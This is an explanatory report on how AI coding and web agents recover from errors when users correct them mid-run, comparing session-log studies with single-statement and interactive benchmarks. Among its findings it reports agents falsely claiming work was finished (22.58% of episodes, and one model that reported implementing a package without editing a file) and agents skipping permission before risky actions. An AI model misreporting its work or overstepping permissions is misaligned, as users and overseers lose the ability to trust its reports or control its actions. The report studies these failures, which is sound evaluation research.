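# Evaluating error recovery in AI agents that users can correct during a run

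## How users correct AI agents while they work

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the user, an agent reads and changes files, runs programs and uses the results to choose its next step. Most of what researchers know about agents in daily use comes from programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through its public interface.

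People seldom leave a coding agent alone until it is done. They watch it work, object and ask it to fix things. Error recovery covers whether the agent then corrects the work and how much effort that takes from the user.

### A session with one misunderstanding

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add pagination to a web shop's product list. The agent reads the code, edits three files and tries to run the project's tests. The command fails because the agent typed the wrong path. It corrects the path, the tests pass, and it reports that pagination works. The developer opens the page and finds a list that keeps loading products as she scrolls. She tells the agent that she wanted numbered pages. The agent rebuilds the list, and this time she accepts it.

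The session is invented, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same confusion of pagination with infinite scroll in logs of real sessions.

All of the developer's messages reach the model through the harness, the software that also gives the model its tools and keeps the history. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex CLI (from OpenAI) and Copilot CLI (from GitHub) are harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the model and the harness together.

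The run covers everything from her opening request to the final state of the files. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, so this run has two turns, the first of which contains many tool calls. It is common for a run to have few turns with many actions in each. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten agent actions for each user message.

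A verifier decides whether the work is correct. It can be a set of tests, a list of rules, or another model acting as judge. In the shop example, the verifier was the shop's tests, which passed while the page was still wrong because nobody had written a test for numbered pages. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with verifiers, used to compare agents. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, gives the agent a problem report from a popular Python project and then runs the project's tests. The agent passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. No user reviews the work or gives the agent feedback.

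Her complaint is a correction because it concerns something she had already asked for. If she had liked the page and then asked for a button that jumps to the last product, that would have been a new requirement and wouldn't have implied that the agent had made a mistake. The distinction can be unclear, since the word "pagination" may not have fully specified what she wanted, but an agent that doesn't distinguish corrections from new requirements will handle one of them badly.

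### Who notices the error

The agent made two errors in its first turn. It caught the wrong path by itself because the command line returned an error message. Nothing in its environment showed that the scrolling list was also a mistake, so the developer had to point it out, since only she knew what she had meant.

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring how often each kind of correction occurs. From 20,574 real sessions, they extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer's pushback showed that something had gone wrong. Only 1,504 of these episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the log, partly because people report failures more readily than they confirm successes. Among the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

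It would be a mistake to read 2.99% as the rate at which agents catch their own errors. An episode entered the data only if the developer objected, so a path that an agent mistyped and quietly fixed never counted. The differences between kinds of error are more informative. For malformed commands, wrong paths and similar slips, Tang and colleagues give a self-corrected share of 20.21%, which they put down to the immediate feedback from the command line. (This has to be a share of the visibly resolved slips. Only about 45 episodes in the whole dataset ended in self-correction, far too few to be a fifth of the roughly 460 slips.)

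The user also can't simply trust the agent's own account, because the agent misreported its work in 22.58% of episodes, typically by saying the work was finished when it wasn't.

### Between turns, or in the middle of one

The developer in the example waited for the agent to finish, but she could have watched its edits and stopped it at the first sign of infinite scroll. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions, includes a similar case. A user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

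An interruption is any message or stop command that arrives before the turn is over. Unlike a message sent between turns, it may arrive when the work is half done. For example, according to GitHub's documentation, when a user cancels an operation in Copilot CLI, a file write already under way completes and the agent abandons the remaining changes. The next turn then starts from a partly edited project.

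A message sent in the middle of a turn does not necessarily stop the agent, and products differ in when they pass it to the model. If the agent is running tools, Claude Code holds the message until they finish and then delivers it within the same turn, while pressing Esc stops the turn (Anthropic, *Interactive mode*). GitHub's Copilot CLI treats any message sent while the agent is working as steering for the current task. In Codex CLI, pressing Tab saves a message for the next turn (OpenAI, *Codex CLI features*).

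Users also seem to choose when to interrupt. In SWE-chat, the tool call that ends Claude Code's planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Many users, then, read the plan and interrupt before the agent has changed any code.

### How often users object

SWE-chat is the best public evidence on how often users correct coding agents. Its data comes from developers who installed a tool from Entire.io that records their sessions with coding agents and links each session to the code they eventually save. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

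In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In a further 45.7% they let the agent finish and then pushed back. Half of all turns, in other words, met with resistance of some kind. (Tang and colleagues quote 5% and 41%, which come from the much smaller first release.)

Baumann and colleagues sort pushback under three labels:

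- *Correction*: the user redirects the agent, by supplying missing context, pointing out a mistake or changing direction ("you changed the wrong file").
- *Rejection*: the user refuses or reverts the work without explaining what would be better ("undo that").
- *Failure report*: the user reports that the result doesn't work ("the tests are failing").

The first label also covers changed requirements, so a user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" counts as correcting the agent, even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in code editors and found that developers refine a request step by step instead of specifying the whole task at the start. Some unknown part of the 45.7% therefore comes from people working out what they want, with no error by the agent.

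A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the pushback labels after reading each prompt and the whole conversation before it. On 100 prompts whose correct labels two people had settled, the model chose the right label 67% of the time and correctly judged whether the prompt was pushback at all 79% of the time. The two people, working separately on 90 prompts, had agreed on whether a prompt was pushback in 94.4% of cases. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better than Qwen, at 83%, but cost too much to run on every prompt.

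An error rate of one in five is large relative to the 45.7% figure. If all the errors ran in one direction, the true share of turns with an objection could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%. The errors probably run in both directions and partly cancel out. Baumann and colleagues caution against taking the labels at face value, and the result is better read as "very often" than as an exact percentage.

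The pushback rate hardly depends on how much of the code the agent writes. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines that the developer saved, a style known as vibe coding, and users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in the others. The subject of the work matters more. Prompts about user interfaces had a pushback rate of 74%, perhaps because anyone can see at a glance that a page looks wrong.

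A second set of labels describes the user over a whole session. *Expert nitpickers* keep a stable goal and correct how the agent carries it out. *Vague requesters* give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent. *Mind changers* revise the goal itself, and an "other" category covers the remaining users. Expert nitpickers are the most common type, even in vibe coding, where they account for 36.7% of sessions. Mind changers appear in only 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. This suggests that most objections counted under the wide correction label concern execution rather than a changed goal. The evidence is modest, because the labelling model matched the human answer for 69% of sessions and a nitpicker can still add a new request.

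These findings come from 589 people who chose to publish their sessions. They were early adopters of a new tool and were working on open-source code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Developers working on private company code with stricter review may behave differently.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's autonomy study covers a much larger population, Claude Code users as a whole, but the company is studying its own product. The study's main result is that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

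Anthropic infers that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers check every action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data don't confirm it, and Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also required approval of each action by default, so part of the trend may be users changing the settings to suit themselves. In August 2026, automatic checks replaced user approval as the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The approval figures predate that change.

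Users don't always interrupt an agent because it made an error. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue on their own (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed the requirements (5%). The list isn't exhaustive, and for privacy reasons nobody at the company could check the groups by reading the sessions. But a researcher who counted every logged interruption as an agent error would be wrong in at least a third of cases.

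The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. If it had asked the developer of the web shop whether to use numbered pages or continuous scrolling, the developer would have had nothing to correct. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops.

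In SWE-chat, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising. Different definitions may explain part of it. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to a special question tool, whereas Anthropic's reasons for stopping include requests for passwords, approvals and test results. The two studies also had different users. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of sessions, it is unclear whether agents ask more or less often than people interrupt.

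### Corrections that leave no trace

A developer who dislikes a line of code can fix it by hand without telling the agent. SWE-chat gives a rough estimate of how often this happens by comparing what agents wrote with what people kept. Before saving their work, users deleted about 30% of the lines that agents had produced. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions and found that in 92 the code had not reappeared in any form. Not every deletion marks an error, but many must be corrections that the agent was never told about.

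To undo a mistake in Copilot CLI, the user can rewind the session to an earlier prompt, restore the files and edit the request. According to GitHub's documentation, this removes all later messages from the session. The agent then starts again from the edited request, with no correction in its history to respond to.

SWE-chat may be missing the worst failures, because it doesn't include sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything. The sessions it does include therefore probably went better than average.

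The outcome of a troubled session also depends on the user's expertise. In Anthropic's study of expertise, troubled sessions (those with failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user) still ended in verified success 15% of the time for users Claude rated as experts in the task, and 4% of the time for novices. Verified success meant that Claude judged the goal met and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared only sessions of similar kind and value, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the measure is slightly circular because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user.

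A good recovery in a log may reflect a capable agent or a user who knew exactly what to say. The log records only how one agent responded to a correction, not how a different agent would have responded to the same message.

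## What a task stated once can and cannot show

Session logs are a poor basis for comparing agents because each agent worked for different users on different tasks. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by leaving the user out. In this setup, called single-statement evaluation, the agent receives the whole task in one message and works until it stops or exhausts its budget. A verifier then grades the state the agent leaves behind.

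SWE-bench Verified is the standard example of a benchmark that states each task once. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs the benchmark, using 484 of the 500 tasks and capping each attempt at 2 million new tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) plus 20 million tokens reread from a cache. A model that passes either limit has to submit its code as it stands.

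An agent can still recover from errors that its tools report, such as the mistyped path in the web shop session, and its score includes those repairs. The score can't include repairs that the agent would have made only if the user objected, such as replacing the scrolling list with numbered pages.

### What the format does well

The main advantage is that results are easier to compare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has results for 134 systems on the same 500 tasks, so anyone can compare two of them task by task. Differences between harnesses can still make models harder to compare, but using a common harness removes those differences. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a round of results that the AI companies had not reported themselves. The benchmark's maintainers had run the current models through one small shared agent.

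Other people can also repeat the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own harness. It also documents the hardware used, because infrastructure can affect the results. Small repairs to the task list matter less. Epoch AI calculates that removing the tasks it considers faulty would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

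Stating the task only once also makes a test cheaper. Evaluators don't have to build, check or pay for a simulated user, and an agent takes fewer steps when nobody asks it to do more work.

Finally, the score measures what the agent does without help. In a log of a session with a user, a good recovery may be due more to the user than to the agent. Stating the task once, with no user to step in, rules this out. Some real jobs are also done this way. A developer who queues a well-specified bug fix overnight and reads the result in the morning wants to know how often the agent succeeds alone.

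### Repairs that the score leaves out

Most developers don't work that way, and for them a success rate without corrections can point to the wrong agent. Suppose an agent completes a task unaided with probability *p*. If it fails, the user sends one correction, and the agent then repairs the work with probability *r*. Its overall chance of success is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

where the first term covers the tasks that needed no help and the second covers the failures that the correction rescued. In the vocabulary of recovery measures, *r* is the recovery rate for an allowance of one correction.

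Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A completes 60 alone (*p* = 0.60) and repairs 10 of its 40 failures after a correction (*r* = 0.25), so it finishes 70. Agent B completes 50 alone (*p* = 0.50) and repairs 35 of its 50 failures (*r* = 0.70), so it finishes 85. A scores ten points higher on a single-statement benchmark, but a user who sends one correction per failure gets 15 more finished tasks from B. B would finish more tasks than A with any *r* above 0.40. A single-statement benchmark cannot measure *r*, because each run ends when the first correction would arrive.

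The arithmetic rests on several assumptions:

- The user notices every failure. Someone who can't read code may accept broken work, and then the second term shrinks.
- Both agents get equally helpful corrections. A user who names the faulty function gives more help than one who writes "still broken".
- Each agent's *r* refers to its own failures. A solves more tasks alone, so the ones it fails may be harder on average, and its low *r* doesn't prove that it responds worse to the same correction. The totals of 70 and 85 are still comparable.
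- Successes stay successes. The formula has no term for a user message that leads the agent to break something that worked.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold. If later messages lead an agent to spoil a finished task with probability *b*, the first term becomes *p*(1 − *b*). If agent A never spoiled a finished task, agent B's lead would disappear at *b* = 0.30.

There is some evidence that such losses are common. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 101 command-line tasks in two modes with the same verifier. In one mode, the agent got the full specification at the start. In the other, a scripted user released it in pieces, changed requirements and sometimes stated false premises. Across eleven models running in Claude Code, the average pass rates were almost identical, at 47.4% without the user and 46.8% with the user. But 17.9% of runs went from fail to pass when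 the user was present, and 18.5% went from pass to fail.

These figures can't be used as estimates of *r* and *b*, because Liu and colleagues compared separate runs, and agents often get different results on the same task from one run to the next. Even if the two modes were identical, an agent that passed every task half the time would go from pass to fail in 25% of pairs of runs and from fail to pass in another 25%. Some of the switching is therefore due to chance. But the near-equal averages aren't evidence that the user made no difference, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others.

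### Effort, damage and forgotten instructions

Even a perfect estimate of *r* would leave out the user's effort. In the example, agent B needs 50 corrections per 100 tasks and agent A needs 40. Whether 15 more finished tasks are worth ten more messages depends on the user and on how long each message takes to write. The quality of the conversation can also differ from the quality of the result. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (King, 2026) found that ratings of how natural and coherent an agent's dialogue was did not correlate perfectly with how many tasks it resolved.

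A final grade can also miss damage done during the run. An agent that deletes a customer table, is told about it and restores an old backup may end with code that passes every test. In *RealCLI*, 91.0% of successful runs with a user failed at least one check on the agent's conduct, such as getting permission before a risky action or pointing out conflicting instructions. Each task had about 16 checks, so failing one doesn't make an agent dangerous, but passing the verifier was weak evidence of good conduct.

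An agent may also follow an instruction at first and later drop it. In a single-statement test, all the requirements are in one message, and nothing arrives afterwards to displace them. Liu and colleagues found that the models passed 98.8% of the scenarios in which the user changed requirements several times in a row, but only 54.4% of those that tested whether an earlier constraint still held. They passed 29.3% when instructions from different turns conflicted. The user may not learn of the lapse from the conversation. In 53.3% of cases where the delivered work broke a constraint and communication checks applied, the agent passed all of those checks.

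A task stated once can test for only some regressions. SWE-bench Verified checks whether the agent broke the project's existing behaviour, but an agent given one request never has to keep its earlier additions working as it makes later edits. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents in most cases scored 22 to 40 points higher when each round started from a correct reference version of the code than when they had to keep building on their own code. The weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the best ones failed more often on corrections and regressions. If that pattern is general, tests that state the task once become less informative about the remaining failures as agents improve.

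Users also change the code themselves. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which the user edits files during the run, some open-source models that performed well on autonomous tests did much worse. In 63.3% of failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end.

### SWE-Interact: the same tasks with and without a user

The most direct measurement of the gap in coding comes from *SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026), a study from Scale AI, which builds data and evaluations for AI developers. The study used 75 tasks with long, layered requirements, 25 each from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE Atlas, which are benchmarks that state each task once. Each model attempted the tasks in their original form and then again with a simulated user, and the same verifier graded both versions.

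The simulated user is a language model that has the complete task description and plays a busy developer. It opens with a short, vague request, asks for a quick plan and approves almost any reasonable one. Once the agent commits some code, the simulated user uses commands to search and read files in the workspace. It then raises one problem at a time, specifying the exact detail required, until it accepts the work. It can't run tests and isn't told what the verifier checks. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled its manner on the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat.

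Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% of tasks to 26.7%, and GPT 5.5 from 48.0% to 24.7%, averaged over two runs. The table lists these runs separately, each with a different model playing the nitpicker, and adds a run with a plainer, "neutral" user.

| Agent's model | Whole task in one message | Neutral user | Nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker played by GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
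| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

The two leaders' scores fell too far for chance to explain. With the nitpicker, the 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 20.2% to 34.3%. Its unaided score of 50.7% comes from a single run of 75 tasks, but even that implies an unaided rate of roughly 40% or more. Sonnet 4.6 lost only about two and a half points, well within the noise, and moved from last place to third.

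In conversations with the user, Opus 4.8 took 3.2 times as many steps, and its cost per attempt rose from $5.09 to $11.80. GPT 5.5 took 3.9 times as many, and its cost rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Fewer attempts also succeeded, so the cost of each task that Opus 4.8 solved rose from about $10 to about $44.

The two conditions differ in when the agent learns the requirements, so the fall does not measure only how badly agents handle corrections. With the single message, the agent knows every requirement from the start, whereas with the nitpicker it learns many of them only after it has written code. For example, the user may complain that a constructor has the wrong name. If the user never mentioned a name before, that complaint is a new requirement, even though it sounds like a correction.

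The gradual release of requirements doesn't seem to explain most of the fall either. The neutral user has neither the nitpicker's personality nor its rules for withholding information, and it supplies the requirements when the agent asks, usually within three or four exchanges. Opus 4.8 still scored only 29.3% with this user, a loss about three quarters as large as in the matching nitpicker run. The simulated user's retelling may drop exact details that the tests check, or the extra procedure of plans, commits and reviews may lower the score. A user that pasted the original task text word for word would help to separate these explanations.

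#### Why the runs failed

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs, giving each run every label that applied from a set of five. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions accounted for about 14%, and regressions for less than 10%.

An agent can make a correct repair and later lose it. In one such regression, the user told the agent that a list-merging tool should fall back to appending when a merge strategy had no matching key. The agent made a revision specifically for this. Later revisions changed the surrounding code, and the final version no longer appended in that case.

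The stronger models, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, failed most of the tasks, but seldom mainly because they hadn't found out what the user wanted. According to a scoring model, they eventually addressed more than 90% of the stated goals on average. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user had revealed the rest of what they wanted.

The remaining 12% or so of the labels were the simulator's fault, because the simulated user never mentioned something that the verifier required. In one task, the tests called a function without its second argument and expected a built-in default, which the user had not asked for. Since a run can carry several labels, the share of failed runs with this problem is probably higher than 12%. It is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because about a third of Opus 4.8's failures would have to be wrongly counted for its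 score to return to the unaided level.

#### How much depends on the simulated user

The nitpicker nearly doubled the number of exchanges for four of the five models compared with the neutral user, and lowered the scores of the same four by 2.7 to 6.7 points. Kimi K2.6's score rose by 1.3 points. With 75 tasks per run, none of these score differences is convincing alone, although most are decreases.

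The choice of model to simulate the user had a less consistent effect. GPT 5.5 followed the persona more closely than Opus 4.7 did. It spread the requirements over more messages and inspected the workspace far more often, making 90 tool calls per run against Opus 4.7's 19 when Opus 4.8 was the agent. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that this more thorough user leads to better final work, but in the table only two of the five agents, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did better with it. As agents, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse, and Kimi K2.6 did equally well with either user.

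The winner also depends on which model plays the user. GPT 5.5 leads by 2.6 points when Opus 4.7 plays the user, and Opus 4.8 leads by 6.7 when GPT 5.5 does. The benchmark is good evidence that working through a simulated user is much harder for the leading models than working from a full specification, but it doesn't reliably show whether GPT 5.5 or Opus 4.8 handles a user better.

### Should interactive tests replace fixed ones?

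Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that interactive tests should supplement fixed ones rather than replace them. They describe an evaluation as a way of turning evidence into a judgment. In a fixed test the evidence is the final answer, and in an interactive test it is the whole record of actions, replies and changes of state. Which test is needed depends on the claim that the score has to support. If the task and the final answer contain everything relevant, the fixed test is better because it is cheaper and easier to reproduce. The interactive test is necessary when the agent's earlier behaviour changes what it meets later and that change matters to the judgment.

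Xuan and colleagues answer several objections, including that long runs, simulated users and repeated trials could make good evaluation too expensive for small research groups. They grant this and advise against making every test interactive. They add that many fixed tests already produce detailed logs that testers discard, so testers could learn more from runs they have already paid for. Those logs can show wasted steps or unsafe commands, but they can't show how an agent responds to corrections, because the user in a single-statement run sends no messages after the first.

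Their position also predicts that fixed and interactive tests will partly agree in how they rank agents, which other work can check. If the rankings were identical, adding interactive tests would be little help to anyone choosing an agent, and if they were unrelated, fixed tests would be no guide to collaborative work.

*SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the same 30 long programming tasks, both in a single message and in conversation with four kinds of simulated user. The two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.873, where 1 would mean an identical order. The same model came first in both, and the next two swapped places.

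When given the task in a single message, the models passed an average of 60.3% of the tests for the requested features. They passed 21.8% with a simulated non-programmer and 75.9% with a simulated software architect, who checks the work systematically. The single-message score predicted the models' ranking fairly well, but not the results any particular user would get.

Other benchmarks report larger changes in ranking. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues), an earlier study of ten models on three datasets, found that the models' ranking often changed greatly once a simulated user gave feedback. In *EvoCode-Bench*, the best single-round agent came third when it had to keep building on its own code. In *UserSWE* (2026), the leading agent changes with the number of turns allowed.

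These results can be reconciled. The eleven models in *SWE-Journey* score between 38% and 69% on the single-message version, a spread wide enough for the overall order to hold while models with similar scores trade places. Even there, the models ranked seventh and tenth swapped positions. A buyer could reasonably use a single-statement benchmark to discard weak agents, but should not rely on it to choose among the best few.

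The evidence therefore supports using both fixed and conversational tests, and the instability of simulated users is a further reason to keep the fixed one. Without Opus 4.8's 50.7% on the original tasks, nobody could tell whether its 26.7% in *SWE-Interact* reflected the conversation or the difficulty of the tasks. But although *RealCLI*, *SWE-Interact* and *SWE-Journey* all pair a full specification with a conversation, none of them measures *r*. Measuring it would require a user who states the whole task first and speaks only after a failure, and a verifier that grades the work both before and after the correction.

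## Decide which errors and which corrections to test

The chance *r* that an agent repairs its work after a correction depends on the agent, on what went wrong, and on what the user says about it. An agent may fix a crash as soon as the user pastes in the error message, yet fail to find a missing feature when the user writes only "still not right". An evaluator therefore has to choose which errors and corrections to test before measuring *r*.

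### Noticing, finding and repairing

To recover from an error, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find where it is and repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) recommends measuring these abilities separately. A user who sends a correction has already noticed the error, and if she writes "you changed the wrong file" she has mostly located it too. A test with such a precise complaint therefore measures different abilities from a test without any user message, even if both results are labeled "recovery".

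*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that the agents rarely tried to recover unless someone told them to. General-purpose models did much better with an explicit instruction but still didn't recover completely.

An agent can also notice an error without the log showing it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors that agents made in web and desktop tasks. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, but in 172 of those cases they never visibly recognised the error. For example, an agent might flip between two product pages and then pick the right product without acknowledging the mistake. An evaluator who counted only acknowledged errors would miss about a quarter of the 725 repairs.

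### Who caused the problem and who notices it

The same failure can call for different behaviour depending on who caused it and who sees it first.

| Cause | The agent notices | The user notices | The verifier notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | It types the departure airport into the browser's address bar, realises this and returns to the airline's site | The product list scrolls, although she asked for numbered pages | A hidden test fails after the agent has reported success |
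| User | The request says "use the latest dataset", so the agent asks which one | He sees the agent choose a toothpaste he dislikes and realises that he never named a brand | The date format that the user asked for breaks an existing test |
| Environment | A page doesn't load, and the agent reloads it | The agent is stuck because part of a page is missing, and the user takes over | The package server is down, so the tests fail on correct code |

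The address-bar slip comes from Duan and colleagues' data. The examples of the toothpaste and the missing part of a page are based on *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of why people step in while an agent browses.

The most important cell for *r* is the one where the agent made the mistake and the user noticed it. Mistakes in that cell can still differ in kind. The labelling guide in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates misunderstandings, faulty execution of the right idea, omissions and actions that go beyond the request. A bug may need a one-line fix, a misunderstanding can mean discarding most of the work, and an action beyond the request needs to be undone.

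Mistakes in the user's row shouldn't count against the agent in the same way. If nobody named a brand, the agent's only possible fault was not asking. The same guide tells labellers not to record a misunderstanding when users say they were wrong earlier. Users can also send mistaken corrections, and obeying one is a different skill from repairing a real error.

When the verifier detects a problem, the agent receives that result only if someone passes it on. In *Wink* (2026), an automated observer sends course corrections to coding agents. The agent ignored the correction in 37% of the failed recoveries examined, which was the most common reason for failure.

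### Four events that benchmarks often mix

The developer in the web shop example might send any of these messages after looking at the product list:

| Event | What she writes | What happens to the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake | "I asked for numbered pages, and this scrolls." | They stay the same |
| Supplying missing information | "Put 20 products on each page." | She adds one |
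| Changing the goal | "Let's have continuous scrolling after all." | She replaces one |
| Withdrawing a request | "We don't need pages. Leave the list as it was." | She removes one |

Only the first message is a correction, and the other three are new requirements.

Benchmarks classify these events differently. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) distinguishes between revealing a detail, revising it and switching to another task, while *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses additions, revisions and retractions. Neither has a category for the agent's own mistakes, but *TRIP-Bench* (2026) includes error reports among its nine types of user behaviour, separate from added instructions, redirections and rollbacks.

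Real messages can be hard to sort. Baumann and colleagues give an example of a rejection in which the user reverts the agent's committed work and requests a completely different approach. The agent may have chosen badly, or the user may have changed her mind.

The distinction matters because a crude strategy can succeed on one event and fail on another. An agent that always obeys the latest message will cope with a changed goal, since the message contains the new goal, but will do badly with "still broken", which contains no instruction. An agent that never drops a requirement will handle missing information well but do badly when the user withdraws one. An agent that rebuilds the whole page after every message may get a new goal right but damage finished work when the user only wanted 20 products per page.

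*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that scores on one kind of change don't carry over to another. It tested five models on 181 web tasks in which the user adds a constraint, replaces one, or replaces one only under some condition (for example, overnight flights become acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more). On the 107 tasks adapted from Online-Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did best with additions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with replacements and Gemini 3.8 Flash with conditional replacements.

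On the longer research tasks from Mind2Web 2, Gemini led in all three categories, and additions went from Claude's best category to its worst. The categories contain different tasks, and the smallest has only 12, so some of this is probably noise. But the results don't support treating a score on additions as a score on replacements.

Obsolete requests also cause failures. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when it received the final requirements directly, but only 18.4% after the conversations with the most changes. The other seven models' scores also fell sharply.

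The length of the conversation explains little of this. In a separate comparison, the average task score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with extra turns that didn't change the requirements, and 0.469 with the same number of turns and changing requirements. One possible reason is that plans and conclusions shaped by an old request remain in the history after the user withdraws that request. The study doesn't separate withdrawals from replacements, so it can't show which is harder for the agent to handle.

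### Three benchmarks, three different abilities

Recovery-Bench, AgentChangeBench and LHAW all measure how agents cope when a task doesn't go as planned, but none measures whether an agent repairs its own mistake after a user points it out.

#### Starting from somebody else's failure

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test with no user. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and kept the failed runs. It then started five other models from the files and history of those runs.

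The five models averaged 11.2% on the recovery version, compared with 26.3% on the normal version of Terminal-Bench. Part of the drop may be due to selection, because the recovery version excludes every task that GPT-4o mini solved, and those tasks were presumably easy. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score on the normal version, 34.8%, but ranked third in recovery. GPT-5 ranked first in recovery, though it scored only 20.2% on the normal version. Newer models have long since replaced all five, so the scores are now of historical interest.

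Letta also varied what the new agent inherited. The changed files alone lowered performance, a summary of the earlier actions lowered it further, and the full history lowered it most.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the selection problem by running each agent on the same tasks from both starting points. They collected 198 states in which an earlier agent had declared the work complete although hidden tests still failed. The new agent gets the original request and the files, with no history and no hint that anything is wrong.

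All five models did worse when they inherited work than when they started clean, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, GPT-6 Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash from 68.9% to 15.4%. Yet the median inherited state in DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the tests.

Agents seem to fail mostly because they don't notice the inherited errors. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without editing a file. It then reported that it had implemented the requested encryption package. Starting without the inherited changes, the same model passed all 11 tests that the inherited code failed.

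GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, while three other models did so in at most 2 of 30. A user who complains would point out the defect that most of these agents missed, so a low score here doesn't imply a low *r*.

#### Following a customer to a new goal

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 315 customer service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. Five types of simulated customer change goals during the conversation. Its timing measure separately counts the turns from the change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and the agent reaches these three points at turns 12, 13 and 15, the counts are 2, 3 and 5.

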